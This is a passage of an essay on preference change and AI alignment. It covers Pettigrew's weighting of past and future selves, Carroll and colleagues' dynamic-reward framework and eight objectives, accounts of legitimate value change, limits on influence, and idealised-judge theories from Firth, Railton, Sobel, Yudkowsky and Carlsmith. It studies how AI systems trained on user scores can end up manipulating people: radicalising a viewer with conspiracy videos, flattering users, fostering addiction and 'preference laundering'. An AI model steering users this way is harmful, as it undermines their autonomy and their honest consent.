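The members of a society also hold power in turn, and we could put their values into the same formula. Pettigrew's argument from sacrifice applies most directly to them, since he developed it from a case about two different people, Roshni and her grandmother. Citizens who can vote because earlier campaigners risked their careers may owe some weight to those campaigners' wish that people should govern themselves. His argument for favoring nearer selves suits societies less well. A person may treat next year's self like a close friend, but an official who discounted future citizens because their values would differ would be taking sides against them.

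One person can set her own weights, within limits, but in a society nobody obviously has the authority to set them for everyone else, and people will disagree even about whether a larger generation should count for more. Comparing values is also harder across a society, because Pettigrew's matching intervals require someone who has held both the old values and the new ones. A woman who lived through a change might be able to compare her own feelings before and after it, but her grandchildren could not. Her comparison also would not show how strongly she felt relative to her neighbors.

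A society's present members may also disagree about what a change will bring, so there is no single set of probabilities to use. Pettigrew illustrates the problem with an example in which Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film that is either a biography or a political drama. Maura would rate the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni would rate them the other way round. Each is 75% sure that it is the film she would like, so each expects 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 from going, compared with 0 for staying at home. Both therefore want to go. But whichever film it is, their average rating will be −1, which is lower than the average of 0 for staying at home.

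Pettigrew thinks it can be right to overrule this kind of agreement, because the two friends agree only superficially. A whole society might likewise support a change because each half was convinced it would get the outcome it wanted. A rule that required only everyone's approval would allow the change.

In Pettigrew's account of a single life, each self passes the next one the power to decide. A later self who thinks the present one chose badly can at least make the next decision. If a change took away people's agency, later generations could not do that. The last people able to decide would set the weights for everyone after them, and nobody could correct those weights if they were wrong.

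## Which preferences an AI system should serve when it can change them

Developers who train an AI system to please its users have to choose, even if they don't realise it, between serving the preferences users have now and those they may develop later. They usually reward the system when users give it high scores. Those scores can rise because the system satisfies users' existing preferences better, or because users come to prefer what it already gives them.

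Suppose Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. This resembles the young Russian's dispute with his older self, but in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the assistant also helps to change what Alice wants. If the developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may have earned higher scores than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but her earlier self would be horrified.

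Their paper offers a formal way to describe such cases, which later work has taken as a starting point.

### A decision process with changing rewards

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a set number of steps, the horizon H. Because there is only one reward function, engineers can use this model without asking whose values the function represents.

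Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩, has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, each written θ.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world to s′ and the person to θ′.
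- Rθ(s, a, s′) is the score the person gives to a step when she is in cognitive state θ.

A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as values, so it can change without a preference change in the strict sense. The definition is this broad because current techniques for learning people's preferences cannot cleanly separate them. Each reward function also scores every possible step, including those the person would take in a different cognitive state. For example, Old Person's reward function can score the evenings New Person will spend at home.

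A policy π is optimal for θ if it maximises the expected total reward, E[Σ Rθ(s, a, s′)]. A process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every θ in Θ, the set of θ the person could reach. If one policy were optimal for every θ, it would not matter whose values the developers chose.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. A video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a step without one turns him back. He scores each step like this:

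| Bob's values | No video | Video |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Altered | −100 | 100 |

Under his original values, Bob never wants to see such videos, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while under his altered values he always wants to see them, even if he stopped being one. No policy is best under both sets of values, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the developers score each step by the values Bob has when it begins. The first video then scores −100 and every later one scores 100, so showing videos for all H steps earns −100 + 100 × (H − 1). Leaving him alone earns 10 × H. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but the videos score higher over three (100 to 30), and their lead grows with every further step. Yet by Bob's original values, three videos are worth −300. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method based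 on trial and error, come close to this way of scoring because they count clicks at the moment users make them.

One could object that if Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should have scored the first video low enough to keep the videos away, which over ten steps means below −800. Carroll and colleagues reply that the altered Bob could then raise his own scores, the original Bob could lower his again, and so on without end. Adding the two Bobs' scores also assumes that both use the same scale, a problem Pettigrew tried to solve by matching intervals.

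This way of scoring can even favor influence that a person opposes both before and after his values change. In another of their examples, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence changes his values so that he scores being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. He prefers being left alone under both sets of values. But over three steps, leaving him alone totals 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influence gets the higher total because it makes him score everything higher. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the preference that both sets of values share.

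### The reluctant poet

One fix is to score every step by a person's initial values, so that a system gains nothing by making him easier to please. This protects Bob if he starts with his original values. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him videos, and to make him a conspiracy theorist again if he recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob about his preferences again every few months may not help, because he would ask for more videos.

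Scoring by initial values can also reward a system for changing those values. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Becoming a poet would change his values, and he would hate the life. His initial values favor pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, although he would then score every step at −10. A hundred steps as a poet would total −1,000 by the values he had at the time, and the system would ignore that total.

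Carroll and colleagues judge this result undesirable but accept that readers may disagree. Derek did say he would accept unhappiness, and many people admire artists who make that choice. His ambition might well justify helping him to start, but it is harder to see how it could justify years of pressure after he wants to stop.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give a system. In the table, r(t, θ) is the score of step t under values θ. The person's cognitive state is θ(0) at the start, θ(t) at step t and θ(H) at the end. For the first seven objectives, the system maximises the expected value of the objective's formula. "Natural" values are those the person would have had if the system had done nothing.

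| Objective | Formula | Intuition | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(t, θ(t)) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it. | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores, as with Bob. |
| Final | Σ r(t, θ(H)) | People judge best in retrospect. | Ignores all earlier objections. Showing Bob a video pays even over one step. |
| Initial | Σ r(t, θ(0)) | A system gains nothing from changes that it ignores. | Can lock in initial values, or make the later person miserable, as with Derek. |
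| Natural shifts | Σ over t and θ of P(θ(t) = θ if the system does nothing) × r(t, θ) | People should be free to change as they would have anyway. | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and still pushes Derek into poetry. |
| Constrained | Σ r(t, θ(t)), using only policies that leave the natural course of θ unchanged | Without influence, real-time scores are safe. | Rules out good influence too, and may leave little for the system to do. |
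| Myopic | r(t, θ(t)) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future has no reason to shape it. | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable. |
| Privileged | Σ r(t, θ\*), where θ\* is one chosen set of values | If one set of values is right, use it. | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person. |
| ParetoUD | Every θ must score the policy at least as high as doing nothing, and no other such policy may be better for one θ and as good for the rest | Nobody should lose by any set of values. | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies. |

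Few developers choose an objective from such a list, but their training methods resemble some of the entries. Companies commonly train chatbots by asking people to compare finished responses. This is close to the final objective, because a response may already have influenced people by the time they judge it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chatbots flatter people. Proposals to serve what an idealised version of a person would want fall under the privileged objective.

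If Bob starts with his original values, only the constrained objective and ParetoUD reliably leave both him and Derek alone. The privileged objective can too, but only if somebody picks the right values for each man.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove a general theorem about real-time reward that does not depend on the numbers in Bob's case. It applies to finite processes in which a person has two possible reward functions and each action has only one possible outcome. The person's values change only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and they never change back.

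If changing the person raises the best long-run average score per step that the system can achieve by more than some positive amount ε, every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough. In this comparison, the score without the change is judged by the person's original values, and the score after the change is judged by the altered values.

The proof works because making the change loses only a limited number of points, while the advantage grows with every step. Suppose someone loses 1,000 points by changing, and his average then rises from 10 points a day to 11. He recovers the loss after 1,000 days. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he can change back, though the arithmetic is similar. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which a real system may never find during training.

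A short horizon is not a reliable defense either. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and disappoints people later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will recommend it. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also let a system learn to increase its reward by making people addicted.

Engineers may not know how long the effective horizon is. Suppose a video site always recommends the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It chooses one video at a time, but each prediction covers everything the viewer watches afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on new data and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans over the whole session.

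### When every self must agree

ParetoUD is a version of the unanimity rule, under which a change is acceptable only if it is at least as good as no change by every relevant set of values, earlier and later. Carroll and colleagues call a policy that passes this test unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name). A policy π passes if EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(doing nothing) for every θ in Θ, where Θ contains the relevant sets of values and EUθ is the expected total score by values θ.

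They illustrate the rule with Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, teaching, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But both future Taylors agree with the present one that being stuck is worst, so the rule allows the system to encourage either career. The rule doesn't need to put the three Taylors on a common scale, because each compares only their own scores, and this is an advantage over Pettigrew's weighted average.

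The drawback is that every self has a veto, which always favors doing nothing. For Bob, even one video lowers the total as measured by his original values, so the system may not show him any. Θ also includes every cognitive state that the system could produce, however little anyone would trust that state's judgment, so a system that can change people in more ways faces more vetoes. For example, a powerful tutoring system could presumably turn a pupil into someone who despises schoolwork, and that hypothetical pupil could veto algebra lessons.

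Yet the unanimity rule can also be too permissive. It ensures that no self would rather have had the alternative, but it doesn't protect people from coming to value their lives less. For example, it would allow Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent to adopt because he slightly prefers parenthood both before and after, even though adopting greatly lowers the value he places on his life.

The rule also depends on what counts as doing nothing. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat recommending ordinary news as inaction, and admit this is somewhat arbitrary. If an AI system has run a city's buses for ten years, doing nothing could mean leaving it on or switching it off. The rule requires approval only for the option that doesn't count as doing nothing, and that approval must come from everyone.

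### The same numbers can describe education

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. While she is energetic, she also wants to be nudged when she is tired in the future, even though she knows she won't want it then.

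Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects. Still, many people would trust Bob's original values and Diana's later ones. If they are right, no objective that depends only on the mathematics can give the right answer in both cases. A rule that favors initial values would keep Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist but leave Diana on the couch, and a rule that favors final values would do the reverse. Someone could also defend Diana's initial preference, since she is tired and may have good reason to want some peace.

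Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves something out, but they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant and express it as scores. They are probably right about a system that deals with millions of people's hobbies, politics and friendships. But comparing Bob's case with Diana's suggests looking at how each change happens, which a table of scores for the results does not record. The videos may work by giving Bob false beliefs, while Diana knows what a nudge is and can ignore it.

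### Judging how the change happened

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation. They argue that people have "preference-change preferences", or preferences about how their own preferences form. Someone might be happy to lose her taste for meat after reading about farming but not after hypnosis. They mention that a draft of the European Union's AI Act prohibited subliminal techniques that distort people's behavior in harmful ways. On one account they cite, such techniques are wrong because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this account, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, but learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are fine.

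This may help where ordinary second-order preferences did not. Old Person and New Person disagreed about which tastes to have, but they might still agree that nobody should have tricked them into parenthood. They might also disagree about that, since New Person may be grateful for the trick. Franklin and colleagues leave the question of when a preference change is permissible to future research.

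*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of value change. In value replacement, a new value displaces an old one, as when a meat-eater comes to care about animals and becomes a vegetarian. In value development, someone gains a value without losing any, as when a person who values courage comes to value compassion too. In value refinement, someone makes an existing value more precise. For example, a person who understood honesty as not telling lies might later decide that it also forbids misleading people with true statements. All three count as value change only if the person could have developed differently. Otherwise, the person may only have been unfolding a value they already had.

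Ammann then proposes to judge the process that changed a person's values without first deciding whether the new values are better. Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Only Daniel acquired his taste legitimately, because he directed the process himself and could have stopped or changed course at any point.

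Finley's case is less clear. A recommender system shows Finley many videos about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley wasn't looking for a new passion either, and the company designed the system mainly to make money. Ammann thinks this change is only partly legitimate. Most of the influence AI systems have on people is probably closer to Finley's case than to Elsa's.

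Judging a change by its process will sometimes rule out good changes. A button that instantly turned everyone against war would fail the test, because nobody could change course along the way. Ammann accepts this and thinks the alternative is more dangerous. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* requires that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones, so a ban on influence would not meet the standard either. A system that kept Daniel's playlist exactly as it was would also wrong him if it stopped him from discovering jazz.

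People's views before and after a change can agree more easily on what makes the process fair than on whether its results are good. But influence can also change their idea of fairness. Someone who has relied on an AI adviser for twenty years may regard its steering as ordinary advice, even though she would have called it manipulation when she was younger.

### How much AI systems change people now

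Recent research suggests that such influence is common and can happen without anyone planning it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked through dilemmas with a language model whose instructions named no values and told it not to promote any, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. The conversations still temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. Their lasting values may not have changed, but someone could make a lasting decision while the effect persists. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, warns that even brief interactions can shape choices that are hard to undo.

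The effects may be larger outside the laboratory. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems are often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's minds in experiments, and people who use them for longer and in more personal ways tend to find them more persuasive. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the possibility that a system gradually moves people towards wishes that suit its own objectives and then appears to be serving them.

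A change in people's opinions isn't enough to show manipulation, because an honest teacher changes opinions too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from her. It measures shifts in belief to test whether an interface that discloses manipulative tactics can weaken their effect. Disclosure would help Bob if he didn't know what the videos were for, but it would do less for someone who knew and no longer minded.

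*Responsible Personalisation* sets a fuller test, under which influence may be acceptable if it helps a user pursue her own goals, happens openly and lets her knowingly refuse it. The last two conditions concern the process, but the first brings back the problem of which preferences to serve, because Bob's goals before the videos differ from his goals afterwards.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed any attempt by AI systems to influence them, mainly because they wanted to make their own decisions or feared bias. Systems could respect that wish by not arguing for a position, but they might still influence people, as the language model in the dilemma study did.

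### Limits on influence

If some influence is unavoidable, developers could try to limit it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the formalism of Carroll and colleagues but consider ParetoUD so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. In their model, a system maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five limits:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
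- Reflective endorsement limits how much she would object to what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far her preferences move from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity requires that her factual errors, where they affect her preferences, are not expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty gives priority to her ability to shape her own future when the system's estimate of her preferences is unreliable.

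This model represents beliefs separately from preferences, so it can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Bob would endorse the videos at the end, so requiring reflective endorsement would not protect him. Requiring epistemic integrity would protect him if the videos mislead him. Diana's trainer would meet that requirement because it tells her nothing false. But a limit on factual error does not help decide the reluctant father's case, because he made no factual error and his change introduced none.

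Bounded influence is the most direct answer to gradual change, but its formula has two problems. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the person's expected preferences at step t under the system and under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran require Δ(t) to stay below δ at every step and the sum of all the Δ(t) to stay within a budget B. They intend the first condition to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, which could open in a single step. The second condition penalises lasting changes because it counts the same gap again at every step. With a budget of 1, a steady gap of 0.1 uses up the budget in ten steps. A child who learned to love reading from an AI tutor would exhaust the budget just by continuing to love it.

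A different baseline could solve the child's problem. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, who might have given the child the same love of reading. They also accept that leaving people alone is a poor baseline for someone who is becoming more addicted. So whoever picks the baseline decides much of what counts as influence. Kanwal and Tran do not specify which baseline to use, how large the limits should be, or how to measure distance, and they do not test the model on people.

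Of the five limits, empowerment concerns agency most directly. The other four depend on somebody's estimate of what a person believes or wants, which may be wrong. She can correct such a mistake herself if she can still switch the system off, consult someone else or change her mind. She loses that protection if the system keeps her comfortable while her alternatives disappear, so developers would need to check what she can still do as well as how satisfied she is.

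## Judging by what an idealised person would want

When an earlier and a later self disagree, a natural response is to look for a judge who knows more than either. Old Person has never been a father, and New Person may not remember his childless life accurately. An idealised judge who fully understood both lives might be able to tell which was better for the man.

### An observer and an adviser

Some philosophers imagine this judge as an impartial observer. Roderick Firth described the best-known one in 1952. On his theory, roughly, an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. The observer has six traits:

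- Omniscience: it knows every fact except moral ones. Firth leaves those out because the observer's reactions are supposed to explain them.
- Omnipercipience: it can vividly imagine any situation, including how that situation feels to the people in it.
- Disinterestedness: it gives no special weight to any particular person's interests, including its own.
- Dispassionateness: emotions directed at particular people, such as love or jealousy, do not affect its reactions.
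- Consistency: it reacts in the same way to cases of the same kind.
- Normality: in all other respects it is like an ordinary human being.

Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, argues that people can use such a theory even though nobody can take up the ideal observer's point of view. On this account, they only need to predict the observer's reactions, just as they can predict a bat's without being able to echolocate. They can be confident, for example, that the observer would condemn torture. Kawall adds that Firth's theory concerns what makes acts right, and does not tell people to imitate the observer when they decide what to do.

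Firth's requirement that the ideal observer be an otherwise normal human being works well for torture, which informed people already condemn. It helps less when a change has altered what counts as normal. Suppose that over eighty years a society stops prizing independence and starts prizing companionship. An observer who is normal by the first decade's standards and one who is normal by the last decade's could know the same facts, favor nobody, and still react differently to a life spent alone. Firth's other five traits give no reason to prefer either observer.

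In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of her, thinking about her actual situation, would want her to want it. Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids.

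Railton treats the informed version of a person as an adviser, who considers what it wants for the person as she is. This avoids a problem with simpler theories based on what the informed version wants for itself, which is that information changes what a person needs. A lost hiker would be much better off with a map, but a version of her who already knew every path would have no use for one. As her adviser, that version would still recommend the map.

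We could imagine two such advisers, one based on Old Person and one on New Person. If both recommended parenthood, we would have good reason to think Old Person had misjudged his own interests. If they disagreed even with full information, the original dispute would remain.

### Living every life before judging

Some of the relevant information may come only from experience, as Paul argues about parenthood. The adviser would then need to have lived the same years both as a father and as a childless man. About two decades before Paul's book, two philosophers argued that nobody could take in so much experience and still be a suitable judge.

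David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full information approach "unworkable". One version has the judge live every possible life in turn and remember each one. Suppose one of these is the life of a villager who is content partly because she has never seen anywhere else. A judge who remembers ten years in Paris cannot live that life as the villager lives it. Experience can also change what a person makes of facts she already knew. Someone might know all the statistics about hunger but feel their importance only after going hungry.

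The order in which someone experiences the lives may matter too. Suppose a judge compares life in a monastery, which offers calm, with life in politics, which offers excitement. The judge starts by giving calm and excitement a weight of 0.5 each. Living in the monastery moves the weight on calm halfway to 1, and living in politics moves it halfway to 0. The monastery scores 10 times the weight on calm, and politics scores 10 times the weight on excitement.

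| Order of experience | Weight on calm | Final score, monastery | Final score, politics |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Monastery, then politics | 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Politics, then monastery | 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625 | 6.25 | 3.75 |

By the end, the judge has lived both lives in either order, but it prefers whichever one it lived last. Repeating the two lives does not remove this preference. After many rounds, the judge's weight on calm is still about one third each time it leaves politics and two thirds each time it leaves the monastery. Averaging the results of the two orders gives each life a score of 5, the same score the judge would have given it at the start.

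This result depends on an assumption about how experience changes people. If every experience influenced the judge equally, however long ago it happened, the order would make no difference. Nobody knows which assumption would hold for a being with unlimited experience. But in ordinary lives the order often seems to matter, since an early friendship or first job can affect which later experiences a person has and how she interprets them.

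Sobel also considers a judge who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This judge can experience the villager's contentment as the villager does. But verdicts given during each life will conflict, because the villager will prefer the village and the politician will prefer politics. A judge who waits until all the memories have returned will remember caring deeply about many incompatible things, and we still need to know which of them the judge cares about now. Sobel suggests that this judge might go mad, or find the actual person's life so limited as to wish her dead.

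*Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, dismisses the last two possibilities, madness and contempt, as anthropomorphic. That seems right about madness, since we can imagine a more resilient judge. It is less convincing about contempt, because even a sane judge could have a low opinion of ordinary human lives.

Norlin (1995) explains a related objection in a review of Connie Rosati's article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Rosati considers someone choosing between a life of close attention to other people's feelings and a life of stubborn insensitivity to them. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life. To appreciate both, a judge would have to change so completely from one to the other that it would have no personality of its own, and so no standpoint from which to prefer either.

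Rosati also doubts that people would have reason to care about the judge's advice. For example, a man might freely tell his friends their faults. The judge needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, and may therefore want him to stop. If the man has no empathy himself, the advice may mean as little to him as a chocolate lover's recommendation means to someone who hates chocolate.

He might, however, wish he were kinder. Rosati thinks full information accounts have trouble with such ideals, because they identify a person with her current motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds by counting a person's ideals among those motives. The adviser could then appeal to the man's wish to be kinder. But this works only for ideals a person already has, and Old Person had no wish to become a contented bore.

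Others deny that the judge must meet such high standards. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that an all-knowing adviser is puzzling but doesn't show that one is impossible, and notes that her arguments do not apply to an adviser who knows only what the person herself could know. *Against utilitarianism* describes two further replies. Stephen Campbell would have the judge compare lives in pairs and settle for a rough ranking, as people do in everyday life. Anton Tupa thinks a judge can assess a life accurately without seeing it from the inside. Gwern rejects the demand that the judge never err because no moral theory could meet it.

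These replies probably let us rely on the judge for easy comparisons, such as a year in prison against a year of freedom. But the last reply raises a problem. If a life is good because the judge would choose it, it seems the judge can't be wrong about which life is better. We can call a judge fallible only if something other than the judge's choice makes one life better than another.

### Why idealise at all?

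In *Why idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) builds a general challenge on this point. People make sure a watch has a good battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and nobody would have that reason to replace the battery. Similarly, if a person's desires merely helped her detect what was good, it would make sense to improve the conditions under which she formed them. But Railton and others think her desires make things good. Enoch asks why we should then consult the desires she would have under ideal conditions instead of those she has.

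One answer is that people want things under descriptions that may be false. Someone who reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, does not want to drink petrol. Telling him what is in the glass helps him get what he wanted. This is a good reason to correct factual errors that affect a person's choices. It does not explain why an ideal judge should also be vividly imaginative or calm, since a person in a rage may know exactly what he is doing.

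Another answer compares value with color. Perhaps a shirt is yellow only because it looks yellow to people. We would still judge its color in daylight, not under a red lamp, so we can prefer some conditions even when people's reactions determine what color it is. This shows that idealising is coherent, but people easily agree on daylight, and little depends on the choice. With values, they may disagree about whether a parent's love for her child distorts her judgment or improves it, and the answer could decide the case.

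Sobel has defended idealising against Enoch. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch answers him and again objects that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all the responses people actually have. These philosophers could reply that once someone knows all the facts, she has nothing more to learn and the rest is up to her. That is a sensible reason to want more information before an irreversible decision. But it gives authority to the person who decides after learning the facts, and she may decide differently depending on whether she learned them as Old Person or as New Person.

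### Extrapolating everyone at once

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an idealised judgment for the whole of humanity rather than for one person. He wanted the first extremely powerful AI system to be guided by "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had spent longer developing together. Carroll and colleagues would call this a privileged objective.

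Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is really in box B, so there is a clear sense in which Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls the wish that Fred would have under better conditions his extrapolated volition. To describe how reliable an extrapolation is, he uses three measures:

- Spread is high when a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable or depend on chance.
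- Muddle is high when the wishes contradict each other. Someone is muddled if she would complain about not getting a banana but would not want it if she got it.
- Distance is high when it would be hard to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At the greatest distances, she would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky's system would look for wishes that many people's extrapolated selves strongly share. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, he thinks this might justify protecting the world's cheesecakes, but not pushing people to fill their lives with them.

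He thought it unlikely that everyone would arrive at a single grand moral theory, but he hoped for enough agreement to provide what he called emergency first aid and to choose a better procedure for later decisions. The system should keep people's options open where their wishes diverged, and fail visibly and safely if those wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate.

Like Blackford, Yudkowsky worries about letting people in the past veto the future. He thinks even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from marriages between Black and white people. He expects that something about a much improved future would horrify people today, so their horror would not prove that the extrapolation had gone wrong. Yet he takes seriously the idea of a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance who would look at the predicted outcome and decide whether to let the system proceed. The Last Judge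 would have values from before the change, so one person with present-day values could stop a procedure meant to protect the future from present-day prejudices.

He admits the result could be ugly. If 80% of people remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure because he expects he would get several rights wrong and does not think programmers should decide such things for everyone. He writes that the extrapolated volition "has no moral authority" and that he would feel no obligation to change his own opinions to match it.

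*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. If we educated the hunter until he cared about the puzzle, we could describe his new interest as what he would want if he knew more, even though his ambition to be chief did not rest on any mistake about the game. Unlike the information that tells Fred how to get what he already wants, the hunter's education gives him something else to want, so it may be the kind of preference change that the idealised judge was supposed to assess.

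### Choosing among idealisations

Anyone who uses an idealised judge has to decide how to do the idealising. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this decision in his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*. He thinks that human values are mixed up with beliefs, habits and feelings that often conflict. If human brains stored values separately, as a simple robot's program might, we could make people better informed and check that their values had stayed the same. But idealisation is supposed to produce a coherent set of values from the mixture, so we have no existing set to check the procedure against.

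Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to create immense patterns of light flowing between tiny mirrored machines, for reasons he cannot understand. He would rather create a world of happy puppies, which it tells him would be a ridiculous mistake. It may have discovered something precious, or its values may have become alien despite its human origins. A novel could raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but turns its readers into egoists who believe it opened their eyes. An altruist who knows it would affect her this way has to decide whether an idealised version of her would have read it.

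He considers three ways to choose a procedure. The first is to look for one that is best whatever a person happens to value. Full information is the most promising candidate, but if knowing some of the facts does not tell her what to want for its own sake, knowing the rest may not either. The second is to use whatever procedure she favors now, but she may be torn between several, or favor one that would prevent her current mistakes from being corrected.

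The remaining option is to use the procedure she would favor once idealised. This is circular, and Carlsmith compares it to choosing the best voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. A bad procedure can also make people approve of it. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might afterwards call the brainwashing enlightenment. Requiring that people approve of a procedure after going through it is therefore no stronger a check than asking New Person whether he approves of what made him New Person.

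So choosing between idealisations is partly a value judgment, and different people may reasonably make it differently, but some choices are still better than others. Carlsmith notes that hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, so he can be confident that this would be a mistake for him. He recommends treating idealised selves as advisers whom a person may trust to different degrees. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might be like the villain Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self.

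This seems the most sensible attitude to an adviser, but it gives up the original hope. If Old Person may reject his adviser because he dislikes what it has become, he still makes the final judgment by the values he holds before the change, though with better advice.

### Whether reflective people would agree

The choice of procedure would matter much less if all procedures led to the same conclusions. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would come to agree about what to do in any given situation. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he thinks the earlier book was wrong about what makes it possible to rationally criticise the things people want for their own sake, and he looks for a better answer in the nature of agency.

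Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world, is more pessimistic. It considers whether most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but they can do so without sharing any ultimate aim, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. They could therefore diverge widely later, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

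Past changes in moral opinion are also weak evidence that reflection leads people to the same moral views. The people who now approve of those changes are New Persons. Pressure can also produce agreement without reflection. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890 after intense federal pressure.

AI systems could greatly improve people's ability to reflect. Forethought expects that each person could eventually run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought from a different starting point. This could resolve many factual disagreements and correct errors in reasoning that people recognise once someone points them out. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could lead them to agree. Some people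 would go further and let AI systems that reflect on humanity's behalf make the decisions.

But removing these errors may not be enough. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, they may be so strange that people who learn them are unwilling to act on them. If no such truths exist, Forethought sees little reason for people with different starting points and ways of reflecting to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who wanted to create as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

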